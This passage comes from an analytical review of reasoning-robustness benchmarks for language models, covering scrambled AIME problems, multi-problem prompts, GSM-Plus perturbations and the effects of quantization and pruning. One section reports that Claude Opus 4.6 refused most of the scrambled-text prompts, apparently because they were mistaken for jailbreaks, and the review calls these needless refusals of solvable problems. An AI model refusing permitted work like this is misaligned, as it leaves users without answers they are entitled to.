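The average loss across such different tasks depends heavily on which ones the benchmark includes. Only three of the 13 transformations keep the text in its normal order, and a benchmark with more substitutions would have produced smaller losses. Gemini's average loss was modest, but on AIME 2024 it scored 99% with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical one. If it lost about 34 points on the vertical snake in both years, that format would account for about a third of its average loss.

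The models could write at most about 32,000 tokens per response, and a response that reached the limit counted as a failure. Decoding the problem left fewer tokens for solving it. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle, so many of its responses probably reached the limit. Qwen3 averaged 13,000 on the vertical snake, where it solved about 1% of the problems. At most 41% of its responses can have reached the limit, or the average would be higher, so most of its failures have another cause. Golikov and colleagues describe both cases as "cognitive thrashing", meaning that the model keeps writing without making progress.

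### Claude's refusals

Claude Opus 4.6 lost about as much accuracy as a model with 7 billion parameters, but apparently for a different reason. Golikov's team found that Claude had refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating characters. Because the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, the 52% loss is a poor measure of Claude's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, lost far less accuracy under Brittlebench's edits, which left the text readable.

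The team suspects that safety filters misclassified the scrambled problems as jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules, for example by disguising a forbidden request. This is plausible, since the prompt includes instructions to decode hidden text and then act on it, but the team did not test it. Sending Claude ordinary sentences scrambled by the same rules would show whether the scrambling alone triggers refusals.

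Leaving refusals out of the score would not solve the problem, because it would overstate accuracy if the model refused the hardest formats. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 transformed problems and solves 46 of the other 50. It scores 46% if refusals count as errors and 92% if they are left out. If it had attempted every problem, it would have solved between 46 and 96 of them. Publishing the refusal rate next to the accuracy would let readers calculate this range. Refusals still matter to anyone who needs an answer, and they should be grouped with the needless refusals of solvable problems that abstention tests count.

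### Whether decoding is reasoning

Golikov and colleagues use a classical definition of reasoning as manipulating symbols to get from premises to conclusions. Decoding text by tracing a snake through a grid fits that definition, and the prompt explains how to do it. A model that can solve competition problems but can't follow a simple procedure it has just been given has a real limitation. The team considers the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper. The procedure is simple, but anyone who decodes several hundred characters by hand will probably make a few mistakes.

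Small copying errors can greatly lower a model's score even if its mathematics is correct. If a problem has 300 characters and a model places each one correctly 99% of the time, it recovers the whole text correctly in only about 5% of attempts. Many errors would be harmless, since a misspelt "triangle" is still recognisable. But if 30 of the characters are digits or symbols that must be right, about 26% of attempts would end with the wrong problem.

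The comparison between the two snakes suggests that decoding causes most of the loss. Both contain the same problems with the same answers, so harder mathematics can't explain why Gemini scored 34 points lower on one than on the other. The models' fairly good results with substituted words also support this explanation, because the text stays readable and the mathematics is unchanged. The scores mostly reflect how badly open-weight models handle individual characters, so the paper's claim that their reasoning is "overfit to standard textual formatting" is too broad.

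The benchmark could easily separate decoding from problem-solving by checking each model's reconstruction against the original text and reporting how often the model solves the problems it decoded correctly. It could also include scrambled versions of very easy problems. A model that can't answer the question about Nadia's rolls when the text is written as a vertical snake has failed at decoding, since it would have no trouble with the arithmetic.

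Few people will send a model a problem written around a rectangle, and a model that can run code could decode one with a short program. Interleaved lines are more realistic, because software sometimes produces them when copying text from a two-column page. The results for interleaved lines are more useful than the average to someone choosing a model to read such documents.

### Sixty base problems

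The whole benchmark is built from 60 AIME problems, two years' worth at 30 a year. Golikov's team sampled eight responses per problem from the commercial models and 16 from the open-weight ones, for a total of 12,480 responses per open-weight model across the 13 transformations. As with GSM-Symbolic's 50 variants, repeated attempts show how reliably a model solves these particular problems but add little information about how it would do on others.

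Each of the 60 problems is worth 1.7 points. GPT-5.4's average loss amounts to about two problems and Gemini's to about five, so the benchmark isn't precise enough to rank these two models with much confidence. But if a model solves none of the 60 problems, its true success rate on similar ones is unlikely to be above 5%, even if repeated attempts at the same problem add no information.

Contamination could make some models look more robust than they are. Both exams were public before the 2026 models came out, and the transformations leave the answers unchanged. A model that decodes enough of the text to recognise a familiar problem could recall the answer without reconstructing the rest. AIME 2025 is more likely to be in the training data of newer models, so contamination might exaggerate the commercial models' advantage.

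### Commercial and open-weight models in 2026

The gap between GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weakest open-weight models is far too large to be noise, but it could have several causes. The commercial models date from 2026 and the open-weight ones from 2025. The open-weight models have between 7 and 120 billion parameters, while GPT-5.4 is a flagship model that ran on its extra-high reasoning setting. The comparison therefore doesn't show that publishing a model's weights or using any particular training method makes the model fragile.

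Similar gaps appeared earlier with much simpler alterations. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) used word problems far below competition level, and a later version of the paper found that slight changes to a problem made performance fluctuate strongly in most reasoning models, but not in o1-preview or o3-mini. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found the same fluctuations in distilled reasoning models. But those with about 32 billion parameters did much better on average than the largest ordinary models, so size can't be the whole explanation. These problems were not scrambled, so the fragility of open-weight models in 2025 was not limited to difficulty decoding scrambled text.

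Commercial models can also lead on unaltered problems. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* covers SOOHAK, a set of newly written problems that includes research-level mathematics. On the hardest part, Gemini 3 Pro scored 30% and GPT-5 26%, while open-weight models such as Kimi-2.5 and Qwen3-235B stayed below 15%. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 10%, so the gap doesn't hold for every commercial model. These scores measure skill at difficult mathematics, and a model with a low score could still be robust on the problems it can solve.

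There appear to be no published results on the Robust Reasoning Benchmark for frontier models newer than GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 already loses little accuracy on average, so a newer model could hardly do much better. Results on the vertical snake and on refusals would be more informative than the average.

### Several problems in one response

Golikov and colleagues suspected that a model's own earlier reasoning can interfere with what it writes later. To test this, they put several unrelated AIME problems into one prompt, asked the model to solve them all and scored only the last. The problems were unaltered, so the model had nothing to decode. (Math-RoB's three-question inputs told models to solve one problem and ignore the others.) All five open-weight models did worse on the last problem when others came before it. The commercial models held up better, but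 the team tested them only on prompts with one or four problems because of the cost.

The experiment does rule out decoding as an explanation, and the problems are independent, so a wrong answer to one doesn't create a false premise for the next. The drop still has several possible causes. The fourth problem always shares its prompt with three others, so the results can't separate the effect of coming late from the effect of sharing the prompt. A model might do worse even on the first problem because the prompt contains three more.

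*REST* (2025), which also puts several problems in each prompt, is better designed to test whether earlier reasoning lowers accuracy. Each question appears once in every position, so one can compare accuracy on the same problems in first and fourth place without changing the number of problems per prompt. If accuracy fell equally in all positions, earlier reasoning could not be the main cause.

Models may also reason less about each problem when given several. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that irrelevant context shortens a model's reasoning, and one of its tests puts two independent problems in the same message. Shorter reasoning could lower accuracy on the last problem even if the model did not attend to the previous solutions. Counting the tokens used for each problem would help distinguish the two explanations.

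All the problems in a sequence share an output limit of 128,000 tokens. A model that needs 35,000 tokens per problem runs out before it finishes the fourth, and the scoring counts that as an error. Golikov's team reports the share of cut-off responses for the shortest and longest sequences, which is good practice. A cleaner test would give every problem the same allowance.

### The attention-dilution explanation

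When a language model produces a token, each attention head distributes weights that add up to 1 over all the preceding tokens, so any weight on an earlier problem is unavailable for the current one. Golikov and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy intra-query attention dilution. They measured the weights in three of the open-weight models, on selected AIME 2025 problems that each followed three others. For each token of the final solution, they added up the weights on the earlier problems and their solutions, then averaged these sums over heads and tokens.

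In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% of the attention went to the earlier problems. The team interprets this as a failure to isolate the current problem, but the share is small for the amount of text involved. If all four problems and their solutions are equally long, the first three make up about 86% of the preceding text, on average, while the model works on the fourth. Evenly spread attention would give them the same share, so the models ignored most of the irrelevant material. The instructions at the start of the prompt received up to 32.9% of the attention, probably because models tend to put unneeded attention on the first tokens.

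The paper also doesn't report whether the model pays more attention to earlier problems in its wrong solutions than in its correct ones, as it should if dilution causes the drop. A stronger test would block attention to the earlier problems while the model solves the last one. If accuracy recovered, dilution would be a convincing explanation.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a study of how models find information in long texts, notes that researchers had not tested the dilution theory trial by trial against measured attention in pretrained models. It attributes most of the loss in longer texts to competing content (passages that a model could mistake for the right one) and a smaller part to length itself. Earlier AIME problems could easily compete in this way, since they contain their own variables, equations and answers. Finding a passage is simpler than solving a problem,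 so the result may not carry over. Replacing the earlier problems with neutral text of the same length could test whether it does.

Some evidence from newer commercial models suggests that length alone does limited harm. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), researchers added unrelated problems to the prompts for 50 ARC-AGI puzzles, which test abstract reasoning. When the average prompt grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's score fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant over ten runs per condition, though the GPT-5.4 result is compatible with a loss of nearly 8 points. The added text was also supplied to the models and contained no solutions, whereas Golikov and colleagues are concerned with reasoning that a model has written itself.

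The Robust Reasoning Benchmark paper recommends that future models clear their working memory between steps. It cites leaked prompts from Google's Antigravity, a system for AI agents, that mention a tool for marking task boundaries. The prompts suggest that Google finds such boundaries useful in long jobs, but they are not evidence that attention dilution causes errors within a single answer. Users can already separate unrelated problems by sending each one in a new conversation, which should help whether the cause is attention dilution, reduced effort or the output limit.

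## Compressed models tested on altered inputs

Compression makes a model less robust if it lowers accuracy more on altered problems than on base problems. The interaction measures this difference as the compressed model's drop in accuracy from base to altered problems minus the original model's drop. A compressed model's low score on altered problems isn't enough to show reduced robustness, because full-size models also score lower on them.

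Suppose a model scores 90% on base problems and 84% on variants, and its quantized copy scores 88% and 79%. Quantization lowers accuracy by 2 points on base problems and 5 points on variants. The interaction is the difference between these losses, 3 points, which testing on base problems alone would not reveal. Comparing the drops from base problems to variants, 6 points for the original model and 9 for the quantized copy, gives the same figure. An interaction of zero would mean that quantization lowered accuracy equally on both sets, and a negative one would mean that it lowered accuracy less on variants.

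### The eight perturbations in GSM-Plus

*GSM-Plus* (2024) is well suited to this measurement because it alters each GSM8K problem in eight ways. Here they are applied to Nadia's problem, in which she buys 4 bags of 6 rolls, eats 3 and has 21 left:

| Perturbation | Change to Nadia's problem | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical substitution | Bags of 8 | 29 |
| Digit expansion | Bags of 16 | 61 |
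| Integer-decimal-fraction conversion | She eats 2.5 rolls | 21.5 |
| Adding operation | She then buys another bag | 27 |
| Reversing operation | She has 21 rolls left; how many were in each bag? | 6 |
| Problem understanding | The text is reworded | 21 |
| Distractor insertion | The bakery has 12 tables | 21 |
| Critical thinking | The bag size is missing | A statement that it is missing |

GPT-4 fell from 93.3% on GSM8K to 85.6% on the GSM-Plus variants, GPT-3.5-Turbo from 73.6% to 61.2%, and CodeLlama-7B from 25.3% to 15.1%. *GSM-Plus* also gives averages without the missing-condition questions. Scores on those questions alone, calculated from the two sets of averages, are about 68% for GPT-4, 47% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0% for CodeLlama-7B. The missing-condition questions account for a third of GPT-4's drop.

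Three human annotators answered 50 of the base problems and their 400 variants. They scored 96.8% on the base problems and 98.8% on the variants, so the changes don't seem to make the problems harder for people. The 98.8% must be wrong, though, because the annotators scored 97.7% on the variants without the missing-condition questions, and even a perfect score on those questions would have raised the average only to 97.9%.

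### Three quantized models and a pruned one

In February 2025, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, tested 72 small or compressed models on a range of reasoning tasks. They ran GSM-Plus on ten of them and concluded that quantization has no significant effect on robustness, while pruned models struggle. For four compressed models, their tables contain all the scores needed to calculate the interaction:

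| Model | Base problems | Variants | Drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 83.45% | 67.10% | 16.35 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8-bit | 83.95% | 66.78% | 17.17 | +0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | 51.86% | 35.17% | 16.69 | +0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 95.40% | 82.71% | 12.69 | |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 8-bit | 95.73% | 82.78% | 12.95 | +0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 95.10% | 83.65% | 11.45 | |
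| Llama-3.1-70B, 8-bit | 92.92% | 80.03% | 12.89 | +1.44 |

The percentages are consistent with 2,400 variants, 300 of each kind, each answered three times. The base scores are consistent with the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, so each drop from base to variant score compares partly different problems. This matters less when comparing the drops of a model's full-size and compressed versions, because a difference in difficulty affects both versions and mostly cancels.

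All three interactions for quantized models are positive but small. If quantization changed 5% of the answers on each set from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.8 points. The results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B are therefore compatible with either no effect or an extra loss of one or two points on variants.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama has the largest interaction, but the results for this copy are odd. With 8-bit weights, it lost 2.2 points on GSM8K, while a copy with 4-bit weights lost nothing (95.15%). Compressing to 8 bits is gentler than compressing to 4 and shouldn't do more damage, so the loss probably comes from a flaw in this copy.

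The conclusion about quantization rests on 8-bit copies alone, which is its main weakness. Srivastava and colleagues also tested 4-bit copies, but not on GSM-Plus. On GSM8K itself, 4-bit quantization did not lower Qwen2.5-32B's score, but it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's by 3 points and Qwen2.5-0.5B's by 12. The GSM-Plus results don't include small 4-bit models, which are the most likely to lose robustness.

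The conclusion about pruning fits the figures even less well. The pruned Llama lost 31.6 points on base problems and 31.9 on variants, so pruning made it much worse overall but, on this measure, hardly more sensitive to alterations. The 0.3-point difference is also imprecise. At least 32% of the answers on each set must have changed, which puts the standard error at about 1.6 points or more, so the true difference could be 3 points in either direction.

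With a loss this large, the result also depends on how the drop from base problems to variants is measured. The pruned model looks much less robust in relative terms, because the drop rises from 20% to 32%. It looks slightly more robust in terms of odds, because pruning divided the odds of a correct answer by 4.7 on base problems and by 3.8 on variants. Percentage points work well when compression lowers accuracy by a few points, but they aren't enough to determine whether a model that has lost more than a third of its correct answers is also less robust.

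The loss may be due more to a difference in instruction tuning than to pruning. The pruned model's makers set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, then used distillation to recover lost accuracy. They probably started from the base version of Llama 3.1, which has no instruction tuning, while the 83.45% appears to come from the instruction-tuned version. Kübler and colleagues compared a pruned and distilled Llama 3.1 8B with the base version and found an average loss of only 2.6 points.

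Srivastava and colleagues also cite a pruned Mistral model as an example of a drastic decline, but its drop is the smallest in their table, from 30.3% on the base problems to 25.4% on GSM-Plus. A model that solves so few base problems has little accuracy to lose. Without GSM-Plus results for the unpruned version, we also can't calculate whether pruning made the model less robust to altered problems.

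### Missing conditions after compression

The average over eight perturbations can hide a change in abstention, because seven of them leave the problem solvable. The next table separates the two kinds. It shows how many points each compressed model gained or lost compared with its original:

| Compressed model | Base problems | Seven solvable perturbations | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8-bit | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.7 (32.9% to 33.6%) |
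| Qwen2.5-32B, 8-bit | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.8 (37.4% to 38.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 8-bit | −2.2 | −2.6 | −10.5 (54.8% to 44.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | −31.6 | −32.2 | −29.8 (32.9% to 3.1%) |

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the interaction is 0.5 points on the solvable variants but 8.3 points on the missing-condition questions. The 8-bit copy handled about 31 fewer of the 300 missing-condition questions correctly, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The result is weak evidence that quantization in general harms abstention, because this is the copy that behaves oddly and the other two quantized models didn't get worse. It does show that a compressed model can lose 2 points on ordinary problems and 10 points on incomplete ones, which is a good reason to report abstention separately.

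The pruned model recognised missing conditions in only nine of the 300 questions, compared with about 99 for the original. It lost slightly fewer percentage points here than on base problems, but the resulting negative interaction (−1.8) is misleading because the original had only 33 points to lose. The pruned model kept 55% of its correct answers on the solvable variants but only 9% of its correct responses to missing conditions. The lack of instruction tuning could explain much of this, since a model trained only to continue text has had little practice telling users that a question is incomplete.

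These scores leave out refusals to answer solvable problems, which the table doesn't separate from wrong answers. They also don't show whether a compressed model fails to notice that information is missing or notices and answers anyway. If quantization mainly makes models answer despite noticing, a prompt might help, as it did with the full-size models that Gu and colleagues tested.

### Sorting lists with negative numbers

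The same study contains some evidence on 4-bit models, although it doesn't present it as a robustness test. The models sorted lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, first with numbers from 1 to 100 and then with numbers from −100 to 100. The lists were random, so the second set does not consist of variants of the first. But the task and the instruction stay the same, and one can ask whether the change costs a 4-bit copy more than its original. The table averages the drops over the three lengths:

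| Model | Drop, original | Drop, 4-bit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2 | 46.3 | +26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.7 | 27.9 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.9 | 15.3 | +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.6 | 9.2 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 8.3 | +3.7 |

The printed error margins are consistent with 300 lists per condition, so most of these interactions have a standard error of 1 to 3 points. Only the interactions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B are clearly larger than that. Llama-3.1-70B's interaction comes almost entirely from the longest lists. When all the numbers in those lists were positive, the 4-bit copy sorted 99.7% correctly and the original 100%, but with negative numbers the copy sorted 76.3% correctly and the original 88.0%. The two versions were level on GSM8K.

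Qwen2.5-7B is a more extreme case. On lists of eight positive numbers, the 4-bit copy scored 80.7% and the original 94.3%. With negative numbers, the copy scored 15.0% and the original 90.0%. Yet the copy lost only 1.1 points on GSM8K. Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to be the cause, because they should be more common on longer lists, and the copy scored about the same on lists of 16 (15.7%). It may have ignored the minus signs, or written its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. Reading a few dozen responses would show what went wrong.

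The two smallest models that allow the comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, have interactions of about −4 and −5 points. They could hardly sort the longest lists in any version, so their 4-bit copies had less accuracy to lose. Sorting is also very different from solving word problems, but these results still make it risky to assume that the GSM-Plus finding for 8-bit models holds for 4-bit ones.

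### Typing errors and the 4-bit peak

In a much larger study from July 2026, *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues compared six methods of quantizing Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) to between 2 and 8 bits. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (factual knowledge), CoQA (questions about a passage) and CommonsenseQA, and made 4 or 16 edits to each question. The 15 types of edit imitated informal typing and included swapped letters, repeated words, emojis, slang like "lol" and single words translated into another language.

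The abstract claims that reliability peaks in 4-bit models and that quantization makes models more robust to such edits. Both claims depend on entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Entropy is low if one token gets nearly all the probability and high if many tokens share it. The study averages the entropy over each answer and calculates the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower average than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means that every correct answer has lower average entropy than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that entropy is no better than chance at distinguishing them.

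These are the results on TriviaQA for three of the uncompressed models, averaged over the 15 edits:

| Model | Accuracy with 0, 4 and 16 edits | Entropy score with 0, 4 and 16 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.8%, 19.2%, 7.8% | 0.68, 0.64, 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.1%, 51.9%, 28.3% | 0.72, 0.69, 0.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.8%, 70.6%, 50.3% | 0.50, 0.56, 0.60 |

Ayadi and colleagues plot reliability against a model's total number of bits (parameters times bits per parameter). Reliability rises from the smallest models to the medium-sized ones, then falls towards 70 billion parameters. Much of this peak is due to the largest model, which is the most accurate but whose entropy score on unedited questions is no better than chance. Quantization contributes less to the peak, since the uncompressed models show the same pattern.

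The advantage of 4 bits comes from comparing models that take up the same memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up as much memory as a 2-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The larger model usually does better because it has four times as many parameters and its predictions stay close to those of its full-precision version. At 3 bits, and especially at 2, the predictions change so much that the extra parameters no longer make up for it. Such comparisons help someone choose a model for a fixed amount of memory, but they don't measure how a model differs from its own compressed copy.

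Two choices in the analysis could exaggerate the 4-bit peak. The fitted curves are quadratic, and a quadratic curve through three or four model sizes will nearly always bend somewhere. The main charts also show only the best quantization method at each bit width. Several methods were tested at 4 bits, while each uncompressed model has a single result, so the best 4-bit result is more likely to be high by chance. This selection can't fully explain the peak, because a separate comparison of individual methods also found that 4-bit models often matched or beat the uncompressed ones on the reliability measures.

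The claim that "quantization enhances the robustness" is based mainly on tests of Llama-3-8B and five 4-bit copies of it. The copies were about as accurate as the original on the edited questions, but the three made with GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ had better entropy scores. The claim therefore means that the copies' confidence was a better guide to which answers were right, not that they answered more of the edited questions correctly.

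Even for the entropy score, results on edited questions need to be compared with results on unedited ones. If a compressed copy scores 0.03 higher than the original on both, the interaction is zero. The paper gives numerical accuracies on edited questions only for the uncompressed models and shows the quantized models' accuracies in charts, so readers can't calculate the interaction precisely. The entropy score is also a poor measure of robustness. With 16 edits, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 22 points while its entropy score rose from 0.50 to 0.60.

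The study limited answers to 20 tokens, enough for a name or a date, so it is a poor test of multi-step reasoning. A quantized model could lose little accuracy on trivia questions but much more on mathematics problems. If quantization lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 99%, accuracy would fall by half a point on one-step questions and by nearly 9 points on problems that need 20 correct steps.

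Average entropy is also harder to interpret in a long solution. If entropy is high at one digit and low at the other 299 tokens, the average stays low, even though that digit may decide the answer. The edits don't transfer well to mathematics either. One of them inserts random punctuation or digits, which is harmless in the name of a country but could turn "bags of 6" into "bags of 62". A test for mathematics would have to leave the numbers and symbols unchanged.

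### Shorter chains of thought

Developers can also make reasoning cheaper by shortening a model's chain of thought, which leaves the model's size unchanged. The interaction works here too, with the short chain in place of the compressed model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Path still be Effective as Input?*, compared several methods. In their own, called UCoT, a small model encodes an outline of the solution as a series of vectors, and the main model reads these before it writes a shorter solution. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when each method aimed to halve the length:

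| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | 92.2% | 299 | 61.6% | 572 |
| UCoT | 86.6% | 140 | 53.7% | 280 |
| Prompt for a brief draft | 85.0% | 151 | 51.3% | 314 |
| Training on shortened chains (TokenSkip) | 83.5% | 158 | 47.1% | 297 |
| Cutting the chain off | 12.3% | 155 | 8.5% | 286 |

Halving the reasoning chain lowers accuracy by at least 5.6 points on GSM8K and 7.9 on MATH-500, far more than 8-bit quantization usually does. But these results are for unaltered problems, so they don't show whether a shorter chain makes a model less robust to new numbers, distractors or missing facts.

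The effect of a shorter reasoning chain could differ between perturbations. It leaves the model less room to reread a condition or check a sum, which should matter most when a variant adds a step. When facts are missing, a shorter chain can help, as it did for the models that Tsvilodub and colleagues trained to stop reasoning sooner. But that training targeted abstention, so other ways of shortening the chain may not have the same benefit.

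UCoT could have a more specific weakness. When Li and colleagues turned the small model's vectors back into text, they found the same order of steps as in the original solution but different numbers and objects. In one case, the steps were to calculate fractional quantities, add them and subtract to find the remainder. Such an outline should suit a renumbered problem, which needs the same steps. It could mislead the main model if the question is reversed or a fact is missing, because the usual steps no longer apply. GSM-Plus contains all three kinds of variant, so running it with full and shortened chains would test this directly.

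## What compression damages first

The 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-70B lost 2 points on ordinary problems and 10 on incomplete ones, which suggests that compression can harm some abilities well before others. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (November 2026), Wang and Bagci reported that this order was largely predictable for questions with short answers but did not hold for long solutions. Studies of quantized and pruned reasoning models show that, in long solutions, accuracy drops most on hard problems and heavily pruned models often never finish their answers.

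### Seven kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci damaged eight instruction-tuned models in seven ways. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. Four kinds of damage were random. They added noise to the weights, set weights to zero, switched off neurons or removed layers. The other three were compression methods. Wanda and SparseGPT prune the weights that matter least on sample text, and GPTQ quantizes the model's weights, in this study from 4 bits down to 2. If random damage and compression harm the same tasks first, the choice of what to remove can't matter much to the order in which tasks are harmed.

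Each model answered 300 questions on each of 16 tasks, including sums, capital cities, copying a nonsense word, finding a code in the prompt and multiple-choice science. The researchers recorded their predictions and pass marks before each main analysis, but several of the later predictions were about outputs they already had.

Guessing makes raw losses hard to compare. Suppose accuracy falls from 85% to 55% on two tasks. On a task with four options, guessing alone gives 25%, so the model has kept 30 of its 60 points above chance, or half its ability. If it has to write the answer without options, guessing gives almost nothing, and it has kept 55/85, or 65%. Wang and Bagci call this share c and describe it with one formula:

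c(d) = exp(−n × h(d))

Here d is the dose, such as the sparsity. The strength h(d) depends on the dose but is the same for every task, and the fragility n depends on the task but is the same at every dose. Three invented tasks show how it works:

| Task | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.7 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy, n = 0.5 | 90% kept | 70% kept | 47% kept |
| Average, n = 1 | 82% kept | 50% kept | 22% kept |
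| Fragile, n = 2 | 67% kept | 25% kept | 5% kept |

The formula is called "rank-one" because the logarithm of every entry is the product of one number for the row and one for the column. Under this formula, more damage lowers the score on every task, each at its own rate, and the order of the tasks stays the same. The formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation when fitted separately to each language model and kind of damage.

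### A shared order for short answers

The formula allows each kind of damage its own set of task fragilities, but the sets were very similar. Within a model, the tasks' fragilities under compression correlated with those under random damage at a median of 0.875, and those under the four kinds of random damage correlated with one another at 0.904. A few extreme tasks account for part of this similarity. Without the three least fragile tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation between compression and random damage was 0.727, still far above 0.184, a level rarely exceeded when the task labels were shuffled.

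How much damage a task can withstand depends largely on its answer margin in the undamaged model. This is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong candidate, averaged over the task's questions. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 60% and Sydney 8%, the ratio is 7.5 and the margin is ln 7.5, or about 2. A model can have the same accuracy on two tasks but a much larger margin on one of them. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility. Accuracy before the damage was a worse predictor in six of the seven models compared.

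The margin should matter because damage shifts the gap between the correct answer and its rival by a random amount, and the answer stays correct if the shift is smaller than the margin m. If σ is the typical size of the shift, the chance of staying correct depends only on m/σ. For this to agree with the rank-one formula, fragility must be proportional to m^(−β) for some β. Across the eight models, the median estimate of β was 1.95, but the estimates ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, so the exact power is uncertain, and Wang and Bagci label this analysis exploratory. If β is 2, halving the margin quadruples the fragility, so a dose that leaves 80% of ability on one task leaves 0.8⁴, or 41%, on a task with half the margin.

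Sums became more fragile with each additional number. The models added two, three or four two-digit numbers, and the longer sum failed earlier in all 20 combinations of model and damage that allowed the comparison.

The models also tended to lose rare facts first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each country and its capital appear together in Dolma, a public collection of training text, and tested only capitals that the undamaged model knew. In all eight models, the capitals that survived damage tended to be those that appeared more often with their country. The median correlation was 0.42, and science answers gave a similar result (0.38). For codes that the model only had to find in the prompt, the correlation was 0.08. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named a more common one, but such substitutions made up only 2% to 11% of its wrong answers.

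### The template breaks before the answer

The models answered every question in four formats that differed only in the final instruction. The table uses 21, the answer to Nadia's problem, as its example. Fragility is the median under compression relative to choosing. The last column applies the formula to a dose of compression at which the models keep 90% of their ability at choosing.

| Format | Required response | Relative fragility | Ability kept |
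|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Rank 21 above the wrong candidates | 1 | 90% |
| Answer | 21 | 1.4 | 86% |
| JSON, a data format for software | {"answer": "21"} | 2.1 | 80% |
| Twice | 21, 21 | 6.5 | 50% |

Even a small formatting rule, such as the unusual request to write the answer twice, can cause many errors. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in this format broke the template, and 79% of those responses still contained the correct answer. About two-thirds of all errors in the format were therefore responses that had the correct answer but broke the template. When the same damaged model was allowed to give only the answer, it got 69% of the failed questions right.

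However, "contained the correct answer" is a lenient standard. A separate breakdown classifies 54% of the failures as keeping the template but filling it with the wrong parts. This is consistent with the 83% only if a response with two unequal parts counts as breaking the template. A response such as "21, 3" would then contain the correct answer, but a user couldn't tell which number was correct.

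Function calling, in which a model writes a command for other software to run, is a more realistic case. Of the errors caused by damage, 68% were format failures, and 77% of those named the right function with the right arguments. The software would still reject these commands, but calling them a loss of reasoning would be misleading. A benchmark that accepts only one format can't separate format failures from reasoning failures. Strict scoring of the twice-written answers gave a loss from compression 2.0 to 2.3 times as large as scoring only their content.

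### Where the order breaks down

GPTQ is the main exception, which matters because quantization is so widely used. Within each model, abilities were lost in a similar order under GPTQ and random damage (0.53 to 0.90). But the order under GPTQ hardly agreed between models, with a median correlation of 0.095, compared with 0.924 for Wanda and 0.927 for SparseGPT. Only six pairs of models allowed the GPTQ comparison, so the true agreement could be considerably higher, but the evidence doesn't yet justify assuming that different quantized models lose their abilities in the same order.

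Long solutions were the other exception. Wang and Bagci tested four models under noise and under Wanda pruning on four tasks: GSM8K with chain of thought, programming, instruction following and function calling. They required 12 of the 16 task-model combinations to keep roughly the same place in the order of fragility, but only ten did. GSM8K became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models. The shared order is therefore a poor guide to the word problems that most robustness benchmarks use.

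Much of the damage was also heavier than anyone would accept in a deployed model, since the damaged models kept between 95% and 8% of their overall ability. Among compressed models that kept at least 85%, the predicted order correlated with the actual losses at only 0.55 to 0.65. Forecasts of the remaining accuracy, adjusted with four test tasks on each compressed model, had a median error of 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 points when assuming that every task loses the same share. The forecasts are therefore informative, but far too imprecise for choosing between two compressed copies that each lose about 2 points.

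The researchers also checked 13 earlier rankings of which tasks compression or other damage harms most. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once the researchers corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same answer format. One ranking that held up showed that quantization harms performance more on harder mathematics than on easier.

### Quantized reasoning models

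That finding comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*. In April 2025 they quantized six reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Qwen and Llama models, and QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning. The tests were GSM8K, MATH-500, 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. Each figure below is the change in average accuracy over the five tests, in points:

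| Model | Everything at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | −0.4 | −1.4 | −16.6 |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | −1.3 | −1.9 | −5.3 |
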